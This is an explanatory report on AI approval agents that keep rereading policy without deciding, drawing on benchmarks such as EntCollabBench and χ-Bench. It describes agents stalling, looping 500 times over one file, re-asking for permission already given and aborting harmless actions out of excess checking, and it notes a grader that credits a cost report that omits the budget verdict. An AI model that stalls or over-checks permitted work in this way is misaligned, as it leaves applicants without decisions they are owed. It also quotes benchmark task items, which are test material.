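# When AI approval agents keep reading policy and never decide: causes, costs and stopping rules

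## What is an approval agent, and what counts as failing to decide?

An approval agent is a language model that uses tools to decide requests under an organisation's written policy. The request may be for a purchase, a contract, a corporate loan, or a medical treatment that an insurer must approve in advance. The agent must find the rules that apply, compare them with the documents in the file, and give one answer from a short list, such as approve, reject or ask for documents. Clerks, underwriters and compliance officers ordinarily do this work, and because most of it is reading, it is an obvious candidate for language models.

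Some approval agents read the policy but never give an answer. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a test suite called EntCollabBench, describes the best-documented case, in which an agent reopened the same policy files until it ran out of room for more text. The failure is odd because such an agent may already have everything it needs to decide. Whether this failure deserves its own name, separate from ordinary error and breakdown, depends on what counts as a decision.

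Developers are already building and testing approval agents. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank that supports human reviewers by extracting rules from the bank's lending policy and checking corporate loan applications against them, one rule at a time. It is a slightly loose example of an approval agent, since it gives a verdict on each rule and people still decide the loan. *χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated US health-insurance system. The agents handle prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment, and must bring each case to a terminal status.

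### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file itself, so the ordinary software around it, called the harness, does that. The harness runs the model's tool calls, keeps the history of the run and can end the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and approval agents run on the same basic cycle.

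The harness puts together a prompt containing the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the request. Software breaks this text into tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the model produces new tokens in reply. If the reply is a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. If the reply is a plain message with no tool call, the loop stops. A retrieval is a tool call that searches for or opens a document and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model receives.

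That text only grows unless the harness shortens it. Every model has a context window, which is the most text it can take in for one call, measured in tokens. Bolin counts the model's output against the same limit and warns that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

In the basic cycle, the run ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, which it may never do. The cycle does not count how often the agent has opened a file or check whether the last retrieval added anything. Designers can add other stopping conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed a maximum number of iterations as a common one in its December 2024 account of agents, which Willison quotes in *Building effective agents*. Such a cap ends the run without producing a decision.

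Exiting the loop does not guarantee a decision either. The closing message may be a question to the user, as Bolin points out. That suits a programmer at a keyboard, but an approval system needs a final decision, the one output that closes a request with an allowed label. Yu and colleagues give their approval agents six labels: approve, reject, require documents, require preapproval (someone else has to agree first), out of scope (no available rule covers the request), and error (a technical failure, such as an unreadable file).

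A final decision also has to be recorded outside the agent's own working notes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the transcript of a run, the complete record of outputs, tool calls and reasoning, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. Its example is a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation. Similarly, an approval agent may write "the report satisfies the rule" in its reasoning on the third step, while the case system, which is all the applicant has to go by, may still show no decision an hour later.

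### One request, from form to decision

The following request is invented, but it is a simplified variant of a task that Yu and colleagues wrote for their benchmark. A company wants to bring back a freelance designer 60 days after her last contract ended. Company policy requires a contractor who returns within 90 days to have a completed background check on file. Her manager fills in an intake form, attaches the background check report and submits the request.

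On the first call, the model's context holds its instructions, the allowed labels, the request number and a list of files. The model outputs a tool call to open the intake form, and the harness adds the form's text to the context. On the second call, the context therefore also shows that she is a contractor and has been away for 60 days. The model now requests the policy file on contractors, which contains the background-check rule and a rule on contract extensions. The extension rule covers only staff from an outside agency, so it does not apply to her, although parts of it appear to. On the third call, the model requests the background-check report, and the harness adds that too.

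By the fourth model call, after three retrievals, the agent has everything it needs to decide. She is a contractor, 60 days is less than 90, and the report is there. The agent should output "approve" on that call and give the background-check rule as the reason.

Now suppose the manager forgot to attach the report. The agent finds only the form in the submission folder, so it should answer "documents missing" and name the background check.

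Or suppose the report is there, and on the fourth call the model outputs another request for the policy file. The harness adds the same two rules to the context a second time. On the fifth call, the model has the same facts in a longer text, and it can again output either a decision or a request to read the policy.

### Five endings behind one pass rate

Testers usually summarise an agent's performance as a pass rate, the share of requests on which its answer matches a reference answer. The designer's request has five endings worth distinguishing, but a pass rate sorts them into only two groups, those that match the reference answer and those that don't.

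| Ending | In the designer's case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | The report is on file and the agent approves | Pass |
| Wrong decision | The report is absent and the agent approves anyway, or it is on file and the agent rejects | Fail |
| Justified "documents missing" or escalation | The report is absent and the agent asks for it by name | Pass |
| Commitment failure | The agent has opened the form, the rule and the report, and the run ends without a label | Fail |
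| Technical crash | The file server goes down before the agent can open the form | Fail |

Strictly, a justified "documents missing" is also a correct decision. It has its own row because an approval settles the request, while asking for the report sends it back to the manager. Escalation is similar, but the case goes to someone with more authority or better judgement. Voboril separates the two in the loan checker, which has one verdict for missing information and another for rules that need manual review.

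The failures have much less in common. Suppose two agents each handle 70 out of 100 requests correctly. One wrongly approves 30 contractors who have no background check. The other never answers on 30 contractors whose files are complete. The first agent needs to apply the rules better, or it needs a person to check its approvals. More practice with the rules might not help the second, which may already understand them and needs something to make it stop reading. If all 30 failures were crashes, the next step would be to check the file server.

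Commitment failure is the hardest of the five to identify, because it means that a run ended without a final decision *although the agent could have given one*. Somebody has to read the transcript and judge whether the agent had already opened enough to issue a label before the run ended. The last line of the log is often misleading, because endless rereading tends to end in an error when the context window overflows (as in the case that Yu and colleagues describe) or a time limit expires. If the log keeps only that error, the run looks like a crash.

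Chen and colleagues sort failed runs by cause, and their categories nearly match this division. They separate faults of the harness from faults of the agent, and completed decisions based on misread criteria from runs in which the agent never took the required final action. But their "abstain-or-stuck" category groups loops and time-outs with explicit refusals to act. A refusal that the agent reports, with its reason, is an abstention, meaning a deliberate choice not to decide because the evidence or the authority is lacking. A supervisor can act on that report, whereas a loop produces only a long transcript with no conclusion.

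The harness is also partly responsible for the failure. Anthropic makes the general point that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. In the designer's case, the model kept requesting the policy file and the harness kept supplying it.

### Why asking for a document is a decision

Asking for the background check moves the request forward in a way that a tenth reading of the policy does not, even though both leave the designer at home and could be seen as putting off the decision. An agent that asks for the report has found that the rule requires one and the folder does not contain it, which anyone can check. It has also named what would change the answer, and the manager can now act on that. Rereading an unchanged policy file cannot produce the missing report.

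Existing regulation makes roughly the same distinction. According to *Prior Authorization API*, a page from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal prior-authorization rule permits US health insurers three responses, and further study without a reply is not one of them. Insurers can approve the request and specify when the authorization ends, deny it with a specific reason, or request the additional information they need to decide.

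Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a regulation of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender with an incomplete application may send a notice of incompleteness instead of a credit decision. The notice must specify the missing information, set a reasonable period for supplying it, and warn that the lender will otherwise give the application no further consideration. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-6* (2022) does this in a few lines, with blanks for the missing items and the deadline. The lender must act on the application if the information arrives in time, but has no further duty under § 1002.9 if it doesn't.

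Neither regulator treats a request for information as a ruling on the merits. In this report, "final decision" has a broader meaning than it does in law and covers any allowed label that closes the agent's own step, even if the applicant's case continues. This broader meaning is useful for judging an agent because the agent controls only its own step.

"Documents missing" can still be the wrong answer. An agent that asks for a background check already in the folder has made an ordinary wrong decision, and a very cautious agent could keep using the label to avoid deciding. The lending rule covers a similar case. When an application lacks some information but contains enough for a credit decision, the CFPB allows the lender to decide, and a lender who then refuses cannot give incompleteness as the reason. The label is therefore justified only when the missing information could change the answer.

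If an agent can approve, reject, ask for a document, escalate, declare the request out of scope or report a read error, it can almost always give some final decision as long as it can still produce output. When the evidence is too thin to approve or reject, the agent should use one of the other labels. Lack of information is therefore a weak excuse for ending a run without a decision.

### What a missing decision costs

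The designer cannot start work and does not know why. She could contest the reason for a rejection, or send the report if the agent asked for it. Without a response she can do neither, and she cannot tell whether the review is slow or stuck.

In some settings, the law treats a failure to decide as a decision. Under the federal regulation on Medicare Advantage, the private health plans within the US Medicare programme, a plan's failure to give timely notice counts as an adverse decision, which the patient may appeal (FindLaw reproduces the text). However, any appeal is against a refusal that nobody has explained, and the plan may have to defend denying a treatment it would have approved.

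Lenders instead face a deadline. For an ordinary consumer application, the CFPB gives them 30 days from receipt of a completed application to notify the applicant of their action. If the application is incomplete in ways the applicant could fix, the lender has 30 days to send either that notification or a notice of incompleteness. An agent still reading on day 31 has therefore put the lender in breach, whether or not the application was complete.

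The organisation also pays twice for the work, first for the model's calls and then for the employee who takes over the case, who probably has to start again from the intake form. An employee takes over only if someone notices that the case has stalled. A wrong rejection tends to produce a complaint, but a request marked "under review" can look normal for a long time.

Still, silence is not always the worst of the five endings, because nothing irreversible has happened yet and a person can step in. In the simulator Chen and colleagues built, an agent cannot edit or rerun a step once it has submitted it. Many real approvals are similar, such as those that send money out of an account or give a contractor a pass to the building. A designer with a clean report who waits at home for a week has a real grievance, but most companies would prefer that to discovering that someone they never screened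 has already started work.

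## What happened when approval agents were tested on company policy?

In May 2026 Yu and colleagues tested twelve language models on 100 approval tasks at a simulated company. Nine passed more than half of the simpler tasks. MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and the one in the rereading case, passed 7 out of 80. The term "decision commitment", for what such an agent lacks, comes from this paper. The paper is good evidence that the failure happens but much weaker evidence of how often, because Yu and colleagues did not count it.

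### Three approvers and 290 rules

The benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with eleven agents in six departments. Eight handle operational work, such as help-desk tickets, personnel cases and code changes. The other three form an approval centre, with one each for finance, legal and procurement. An approval agent can list and read files in a local workspace but cannot access the company's business systems. The workspace contains a folder of policy documents, a folder with the submission, and a rulebook for the agent's role. Another agent sends it the request and the paths of the files to read, then waits for a decision.

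Of the 100 approval tasks, 80 are single-step and 20 are multi-step, with two or three approval stages in a row. A single-step task can still need more than one specialist. In a separate set of workflow tasks, the operational agents change records in the company's systems. Those tasks are useful here mainly for comparison.

Yu and colleagues drew 290 rules from two real sources, the public employee handbook of the software company GitLab and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their software split the text into chunks, classified the chunks and extracted rules from them. Each rule contains a list of conditions that must all hold, the decision that follows if they do, the evidence that would satisfy it, and the exact passage it came from. The software discards any rule whose quotation does not appear in the source, which guards against invented rules but not against misreadings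 of real passages.

The researchers then built each request backwards from the rules, picking one or more target rules and filling in the request to meet all their conditions. They also added distractors, which are rules that almost apply but have at least one condition the request doesn't meet. A program then checked the request against the full set of rules and computed the reference decision. If a rule required a document or someone's prior approval, and the submission contained it, the program changed the requirement to an approval.

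Every request therefore has an answer that a program can work out. Human approvers also get requests on which the policy is vague or contradicts itself, which may give them a good reason to keep reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may not reflect the full ambiguity of real policies. Having a definite answer to every request is useful for studying indecision, because it rules out the possibility that an agent failed to decide because no answer existed.

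### Task T-0001, worked through

The freelance designer's request is a simplified version of task T-0001. In the original, a department submits a marketing project that involves a returning contractor and a customer who has declined the usual product trial and wants a separate evaluation agreement. Two rules apply:

- A procurement rule requires background screening for a contractor who returns within 90 days of finishing a contract. This one returns after exactly 90 days.
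- A legal rule requires prior approval of the evaluation agreement from an area sales manager or someone more senior.

The submission contains an intake form, the screening report and an email with the sales manager's approval, so it satisfies both rules. The two distractors concern contract extensions and cover only "staff augmentation" workers, whereas this contractor is a "contingent worker". But according to the form, the work extends beyond the initial term, so a careless reader could easily apply the distractors.

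The legal agent should approve and cite the evaluation-agreement rule, and the procurement agent should approve and cite the screening rule. A correct label with the wrong citation does not match the reference answer.

In T-0001, the legal agent is instructed to give a legal review of "Contractor Background Screening", but the rule it has to cite is about evaluation agreements. The reference answers also include "not applicable" for finance, which is not one of the six labels that approval agents may use (the nearest is "out of scope"). Neither mismatch makes the task impossible, and the best models passed about four in five single-step tasks, but the wording of the test may have contributed to some failed approvals.

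Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers by majority vote. Each compares an agent's label and rule numbers with a fixed reference answer. All three also took the test, but this kind of grading leaves less room for favouritism than grading essays would. Human annotators agreed with the panel on 48 of 50 cases from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 49 of 50 from Qwen3.5-122B, but did not check any from MiMo.

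### MiMo's score is out of line

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed. The workflow column covers single-step tasks only.

| Model | Single-step approval (80 tasks) | Multi-step approval (20 tasks) | Single-step workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.00 | 30.00 | 52.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.75 | 35.00 | 42.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.75 | 25.00 | 61.25 |
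| GPT-5.4 | 67.50 | 30.00 | 40.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.50 | 40.00 | 19.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.75 | 35.00 | 41.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52.50 | 20.00 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 52.50 | 5.00 | 25.62 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.25 | 20.00 | 30.63 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.00 | 5.00 | 19.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.50 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 8.75 | 0.00 | 23.75 |

The ranking at the top means little, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only one task, 64 to 63. There were only 20 multi-step tasks, so each counts for five percentage points. GPT-5-mini led that column with 40%, or eight tasks.

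Multi-step scores are low partly because a task passes only if every step does, and a failed step automatically fails all the steps after it. An agent with an 80% chance at each step would pass three in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and no model did that well. On the three-step approval tasks, 61.4% of attempts passed the first step, 30.1% passed the first two, and 22.3% passed all three. Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to preserve evidence and coordinate between stages. Indecision could also contribute, but we can't tell from these figures because a missing label lowers them as much as a wrong one.

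MiMo's result is harder to explain by general weakness, and the model seems to have had trouble with approval work in particular. It did slightly better than GPT-5-mini on single-step workflow tasks, but it passed only 7 of the 80 single-step approvals, while GPT-5-mini passed 54. Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model that could not complete any workflow tasks, passed 22 of the approvals. MiMo also failed every individual step of the multi-step approval tasks.

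### Case T-0007

Yu and colleagues describe only one MiMo run in detail, its attempt at task T-0007. In this task, a department called Strategic Partnerships has submitted a project for review, and the question is whether the people in the project's audio or video have signed publicity waivers. The request already quotes the policy sentence that governs the case, which calls for signed agreements with named individuals "where necessary".

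The request first went to an operations agent, whose job was to pass it on. It did so correctly, sending the legal agent the request and the paths of the evidence files. The legal agent then began to read, and these were its most frequent file operations:

| Operation | Times |
|---|---|
| Read the policy on ethics escalation | 500 |
| Read the policy on reviewing material | 42 |
| List the policy folder | 24 |
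| Read the policy on publicity waivers | 21 |
| Read the rulebook | 20 |

The agent should have needed to open the policy whose title matches the request only once, but it opened that policy 21 times. It opened the ethics policy almost 24 times as often. Near the end of the run, it was still rereading the policy on reviewing material, and the top of that document appeared in the log again.

The legal agent's log contains 4,516 events. An event can be a message or a file operation, so this is not a count of reads. For comparison, a successful DeepSeek-V4-Pro workflow that Yu and colleagues single out as unusually laborious took 239 events across four agents.

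The run ended when the text exceeded the model's limit of 262,144 tokens. By then, the legal agent had processed more than 100 million input tokens across all its calls. The operations agent was waiting for a legal decision and instead received a server error that mentioned the maximum context length. The department got no label and no explanation it could act on.

This was probably a commitment failure in the strict sense, meaning that the agent could have decided, but the published account doesn't establish whether it ever opened the intake form. Yu and colleagues write that the agent went through policy files "instead of reading the submitted evidence", and they don't mention the form in their list of its operations. If the agent did not open the form, it lacked some of what it needed for a well-founded approval or rejection. It could still have read the form, or given one of the labels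 for cases that an agent cannot approve or reject.

One of those labels was "error", which the agent never used. For most of the run this was reasonable enough, since the files opened normally and there was no technical failure to report. The context window overflowing was a technical failure, but the model could no longer reply after that, so only the harness could have recorded the label.

Yu and colleagues set the harness to time out messages between agents after 400 seconds and each task after 1,000 seconds. They also turned on automatic summarising, which should shorten the history once it reaches 50,000 tokens. They do not explain why none of this ended or shrank the run before it reached a token limit five times as high. They capped delegation at three levels, but their list of main settings has no cap on tool calls.

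### What the prompt asked for

All three approval agents use the same prompt, except for the role and subject area. It restricts them to the files in the workspace, and they must base every decision on those files. It then defines each of the six labels in one line and requires exactly one label and a short reason.

The prompt also contains this instruction: "You must complete policy evaluation and submission evaluation before responding." This is a sensible guard against hasty approvals, but the prompt does not define a complete evaluation. It sets no limit on how many files the agent may open and gives no instruction for when the agent has read everything and is still unsure. An agent that treats every policy file as possibly relevant could keep reading for a long time without breaking any of its instructions.

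The eight operational agents had a different prompt, which included a rule titled "No Blind Repetition". Under this rule, an agent that cannot complete a task must report the error and stop, and must not "repeat similar steps blindly". Yu and colleagues left this rule out of the approval prompt. In T-0007, the agent that read one file 500 times therefore had no instruction against repetition, although the agent that handed over the request did.

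The prompt alone does not explain MiMo's results, because the other eleven models worked under the same prompt and most of them decided most single-step requests correctly. At most, the wording exposed a weakness that MiMo has and stronger models lack, but this is a guess because Yu and colleagues did not try MiMo with a different approval prompt.

### Which MiMo?

MiMo-V2-Flash's published specifications made it a reasonable candidate for the job. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes a model with 309 billion parameters, built for reasoning and agent work. Xiaomi released its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Its context window of about 256,000 tokens matches the limit in the T-0007 error message. It solved 73.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test of repairing real software, so it could presumably understand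 a page on publicity waivers.

However, the name MiMo-V2-Flash covers several models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Release Note 2026/02/04* (2026) compares the original with two updates. In "thinking" mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the tool-call success rate was 44% for the original, 64% for the January update and 97% for the February update. Xiaomi announced that it had fixed the model's stability problems with tools, and it kept the same model name for developers who use its online service.

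Yu and colleagues do not state which version they ran, or whether thinking was on. Thinking is off by default for this model, according to Xiaomi's *deep thinking* documentation. T-0007 may partly reflect a defect that Xiaomi had addressed before the study appeared, if they ran the original version. If they ran the February version, the fix did not prevent the loop.

The tool-call figures may have nothing to do with the loop, though. They measure whether tool calls succeed, and in T-0007 the file reads succeeded hundreds of times. The agent failed to stop making them. An agent that makes tool calls more reliably could get stuck in the same way.

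The model is also no longer Xiaomi's current one. Xiaomi's *Model Hyperparameters* (2026), a settings page updated in October, covers only the 2.6 generation. The 8.75% figure therefore describes only an unspecified version of an older model, in an unstated mode, with one prompt.

### Nobody counted the missing decisions

Yu and colleagues write that "some models" retrieve the relevant policy but fail to turn it into a decision, though they name only MiMo. They say T-0007 was not an isolated case, and mention hundreds of rereads of a policy on confidentiality agreements and a run that cycled between a policy on sales revenue and the one on reviewing material. They don't give a total number of such cases for MiMo or any other model.

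The pass rates don't show how often the agents failed to decide. MiMo failed 73 single-step approvals, and each failure could in principle be a missing decision, a wrong label, or the right label with the wrong rule attached. Missing decisions can be reported separately. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), a study of question-answering agents, gives both the share of runs that ended without an answer and the accuracy of the rest.

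MiMo's scores on single-step tasks varied widely by department. It passed 80% of its finance reviews, 30% of its legal reviews and 16.67% of its procurement reviews. At face value, its finance agent did respectably, with a score close to GPT-5.4's 84.62%.

MiMo's percentages do not fit the number of reviews in the test. The scores of ten of the other eleven models exactly fit totals of 26 finance reviews, 53 legal and 44 procurement. But no whole number of passes out of 26 gives MiMo's finance score of 80%, and its other two scores do not fit 53 and 44 either. Some of its reviews must be missing from the calculation.

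The smallest numbers that produce MiMo's percentages are four passes out of five in finance, three out of ten in legal and one out of six in procurement. That makes eight passed reviews, which is consistent with seven passed tasks. Larger numbers, such as 20 out of 25 in finance, would give the same percentages but imply many more passed reviews than seven passed tasks would suggest.

If the small numbers are right, about 100 of MiMo's 123 reviews have no score, and its 80% for finance would rest on five reviews, too few to mean much. The obvious explanation for a missing score is that the review crashed before reaching a decision, so ending without a decision may have been MiMo's usual result on approvals. The evidence for this is weak, because the counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages and a timeout or faulty server could also have removed a review. MiMo's very high average token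 use on approvals does not settle the question, since the T-0007 run alone could account for most of it.

Anyone with the logs could do a proper count without much difficulty. The harness records each approval decision as the last event of the run, so a simple search would find the runs without one. Someone would then have to read those runs to see which agents had enough information to decide and which had hit a technical fault. Doing this for one model's runs would take a few days at most.

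According to the paper, each record in the released task file holds the request, the submission package, the target and distractor rules, and the reference decision. Other researchers can use these to rerun the test and count the missing decisions in their own runs. To count those in the original runs, they would need the original logs, which the file does not include.

A new run could also test remedies, which Yu and colleagues did not do. They concluded from reading the logs that approval agents need "stopping criteria and decision discipline", which seems right given the 500 readings of an ethics policy. But they did not compare MiMo with and without a cap on tool calls, a warning when it reopens a file, or the "No Blind Repetition" rule they had already written for the other eight agents. That rule would be the easiest to test, since it means adding a few lines to the approval prompt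 and running the same 80 tasks again.

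## How common is the failure in other tests and in newer models?

Other researchers have counted runs that ended without a decision or a required final action, though few of their tasks involve granting approvals. The share of such runs ranges from about 2% to more than two thirds. It seems to depend heavily on the model, the harness and how many cases the agent handles at once, so it is too vague to say only that agents "often" fail to decide.

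### An early category without a count

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) named this failure in May 2025, a year before EntCollabBench. It tested open models, many with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, on tasks with databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. It sorted failed runs into wrong answers, "failure to commit", replies in the wrong format, and context overflow. Under that scheme, the MiMo run on T-0007 would have counted as a context overflow, although the agent also never committed.

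One of their examples is a database task in which the agent had to raise the pay of certain security staff by 15%. The agent calculated the average hourly rate, found the staff who qualified and made the update. It then tried to recalculate the average as a check and ran out of turns before submitting anything. The prompt allowed only three rounds, so one unnecessary check was enough to fail the task. The prompt also included a warning not to submit an answer unless the agent was sure.

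Zheng and colleagues list types of failure but don't report how often each occurred. Their work shows that agents were already failing to commit in 2025. However, the behavior of an agent cut off after three rounds is weak evidence about one that reads the same file 500 times, and none of the tasks resembles approval.

### Health insurance, the closest comparison

χ-Bench, the simulated health-insurance system, comes much closer. It covers both sides of prior authorization. On the provider's side, the agent prepares a hospital's request and submits it. On the payer's side, the agent reviews the request for the insurer and issues a determination, so only the payer's agent is an approval agent in the strict sense.

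Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of harness and model, all from spring 2026 or earlier, on 25 payer tasks and 25 provider tasks. Each combination ran each task three times, for a total of 2,250 runs per side. Of the payer runs, 17.6% failed because the agent missed a required step, typically the one that finishes the case, and another 8.7% timed out, looped or refused to act. For the provider runs, the figures were 24.2% and 18.5%.

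The two categories add up to 26% for payers and 43% for providers. These totals are closer to upper bounds than to estimates of commitment failure, because they include explicit refusals and agents that skipped a middle step but still issued a determination. Another 14.8% of payer runs failed on tool errors, largely because one harness, DeepAgents, shuts down after a single malformed tool call. Many of those runs presumably ended without a determination too, but because they crashed.

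Most of the tasks seem decidable. A healthcare worker who did not help build the benchmark completed four of five payer tasks and all five provider tasks.

Some of the unfinished runs were very different from T-0007. One payer agent, running on Grok 4.3 and assigned to review a request for cataract surgery, described the routing, the nurse's review and the physician's sign-off without making any tool calls, then stopped. A provider agent on the same model had all the details it needed for a shoulder operation, but it left 16 required fields empty and ended by recommending next steps. A limit on repeated reading would not have helped either agent, because both stopped too early, unlike the MiMo agent, which could not stop.

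Stronger models also left cases open when given many at once. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all 25 cases of one type in a single session. In payer review and in care management (a third set of tasks, which involves enrolling patients in support programmes), the agents finished only three to eight cases per session. On the provider's side, neither submitted any requests. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agent typically had 21 cases open at once. A full context window doesn't explain this, at least for Claude, whose context on payer cases peaked at an average of 70% of the window.

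Putting two agents together made things worse. When GPT-5.5 played both provider and payer on 23 cases, 18 failed because the payer side did not finish the physician's decision. (The reported failures add up to 25, so some cases presumably appear under two headings.)

The behaviour closest to MiMo's appeared in an experiment that removed parts of the 1,290-document handbook that guides the agents. When one of the handbook's two main parts was missing, GPT-5.5 entered what Chen and colleagues call an "exhaustive verification mode" on provider cases and refused to submit when it was uncertain. It did submit when both parts were missing, which suggests that policy text can itself keep an agent from submitting. But removing the text is no remedy, because GPT-5.5's pass rate on payer cases fell from 32.0% to 17.3% without the part that explains the procedures.

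### When someone else has already approved

Two later studies show whether newer models finish the tasks they start, but not how often agents fail to grant or refuse an approval. In both, the approval already exists and the agent has to carry it out.

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026), Deng, Lu and colleagues tested customer-service agents for a simulated shop. The agents had a fixed number of turns to make specific changes that a customer had approved, such as cancelling an order. They left approved work incomplete in 68 of 3,300 runs (2.1%). Each model did 1,100 runs, and GPT-6.1-Sol left work incomplete in 44 of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 6.

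The causes are clearest in a smaller set of 300 approvals, seven of which remained unfinished. In four of the seven, the agent asked the customer to confirm again. One of those requests was arguably right, because the agent had found a price difference that the customer might not have known about. Others asked for permission the agent already had, which is fairly similar to rereading a policy that already contains the answer.

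Deng and colleagues chose their cases to provoke failures and warn that the results do not estimate how common the problem is in deployed systems. They also found a much larger loss unrelated to the model's judgement. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause because it never put the approved step back in the queue. After a repair to its code, CrewAI carried out all 672. Anyone who counts missing outcomes without checking the harness could easily blame the model.

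The other study shows a wide gap between models. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, asked agents to fix a software bug, test the fix and publish it under an existing release approval. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized one, published in only 2 of 32 runs and hit the execution limit in 22. In some runs the approval was withdrawn partway through, which could explain a failure to publish. But in the control runs, where nothing changed, Qwen still published in none of four and Gemma in only one of four. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each published in all four of their control runs.

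An agent that runs out of steps while fixing a bug may just be bad at fixing bugs, so these runs are poor evidence of indecision. They do show that generalising from small models to large ones would be misleading, though Santos-Grueiro cautions that the comparison does not separate model size from tool format and other settings.

A simpler test in the same paper gave each model a proposed action and the result of a validity check. The model had to commit or abort without checking further. On 54 harmless actions, GPT-5.6 Sol aborted every time and requested a recheck, which the test did not allow. Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed only 22. Qwen committed all 54, but also 207 of 215 actions that the check had marked invalid. The aborts are abstentions, so these models did not get stuck, but some strong models evidently require more checking before committing than the task calls for.

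### Decisions by models released since summer 2026

No approval test on models released since summer 2026 appears to report how often a model ends without a decision. The most useful count comes from *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models ran competing companies in a simulated market. Each week, an agent could look up its records and draft changes to prices or spending. It then had to "seal" its decision, all within 32 replies, about 131,000 output tokens and an hour.

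The agents sealed 28,477 of 29,748 decisions. In the other 4.3%, they exhausted the budget 1,215 times, timed out 54 times and ended in protocol errors twice. An agent could always seal a decision to change nothing, which Yan and colleagues record separately from an exhausted budget, so nearly all the missing decisions were ones the agent could have given. The total covers models ranging from GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money, to Doubao Seed 1.8, which went bankrupt in more than a third of its main runs, and it doesn't give a rate for either one. The agents also had no written policy to apply.

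*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) tests agents that have a policy to follow, but it doesn't report how often they keep reading it without deciding. The agents reviewed 300 invented company projects for security, legal compliance and similar concerns, with answers ranging from "go" to "no go". A review passed only if the agent made the right decision with supporting evidence and proper authority. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 94.98% of reviews, GPT-5.6 Luna 83.29% and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash 74.18%.

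These scores count wrong decisions and badly quoted evidence as failures, as well as missing decisions, so they set an upper limit on how often agents failed to decide. For Gemini that limit is about 5%, and the true share is probably lower. However, Canale gave the agents structured facts and explicit rules, which an ordinary program could apply without a mistake. Agents that must search vague policies have more opportunity to keep reading without deciding.

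Two other recent tests use newer models or more cases, but neither shows how common the failure is. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 insurance claims and focuses on whether models reach the right judgements and payouts. In *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol and other reviewers receive written criteria with verified facts and return a decision and a one-sentence reason. Because these reviewers start with everything they need, they have little reason to keep searching.

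A high pass rate doesn't always mean that the agent made the required decisions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of existing tests, describes an office task in which the agent must tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether a $10,000 budget covers them. The scoring program checks only for the totals, so an agent could report a cost of $11,917, never mention that this is over budget, and get full credit.

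### A rough estimate

The table leaves out LifelongAgentBench, which has no usable share. "Up to" marks figures that include other kinds of failure.

| Study and task | Models | No decision or final action | Relation to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, payer review | 30 combinations, spring 2026 or earlier | Up to 26% | The agent grants or denies |
| Chen and colleagues, provider requests | Same | Up to 43% | The agent applies |
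| Canale, project reviews | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Up to 5% | The agent grants or denies |
| Canale, project reviews | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Up to 17% and 26% | The agent grants or denies |
| Yan and colleagues, business decisions | Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | Decisions without a written policy |
| Deng and colleagues, shop orders | GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.1% | Someone has already approved |
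| Santos-Grueiro, software releases | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 4 31B | 69% hit the execution limit | Someone has already approved |

A strong current model that handles one request at a time, with clear rules and the documents at hand, probably fails to reach a decision in a few percent of runs or fewer. This is a guess extrapolated from similar tasks and from Canale's upper limit. Nobody seems to have measured the rate directly, and the approval tests don't include the newest flagship models.

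The failure happens often in some other setups. Small models left most of their release tasks unfinished, and even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 left most of their cases open when they had 25 to decide. The failure may also be frequent in MiMo's approval runs.

A low rate could still matter to a large organisation. At 2%, a company that receives 5,000 requests a month would leave 100 unanswered, and it would need a way to find them.

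## How does rereading use up the context window and the token budget?

Rereading a file uses far more tokens than the file's length suggests, because the harness normally sends the whole history back to the model on every call. A 1,500-token policy that enters the context on the second call is sent again on every later call. If the agent opens the file a second time, the harness resends both copies from then on.

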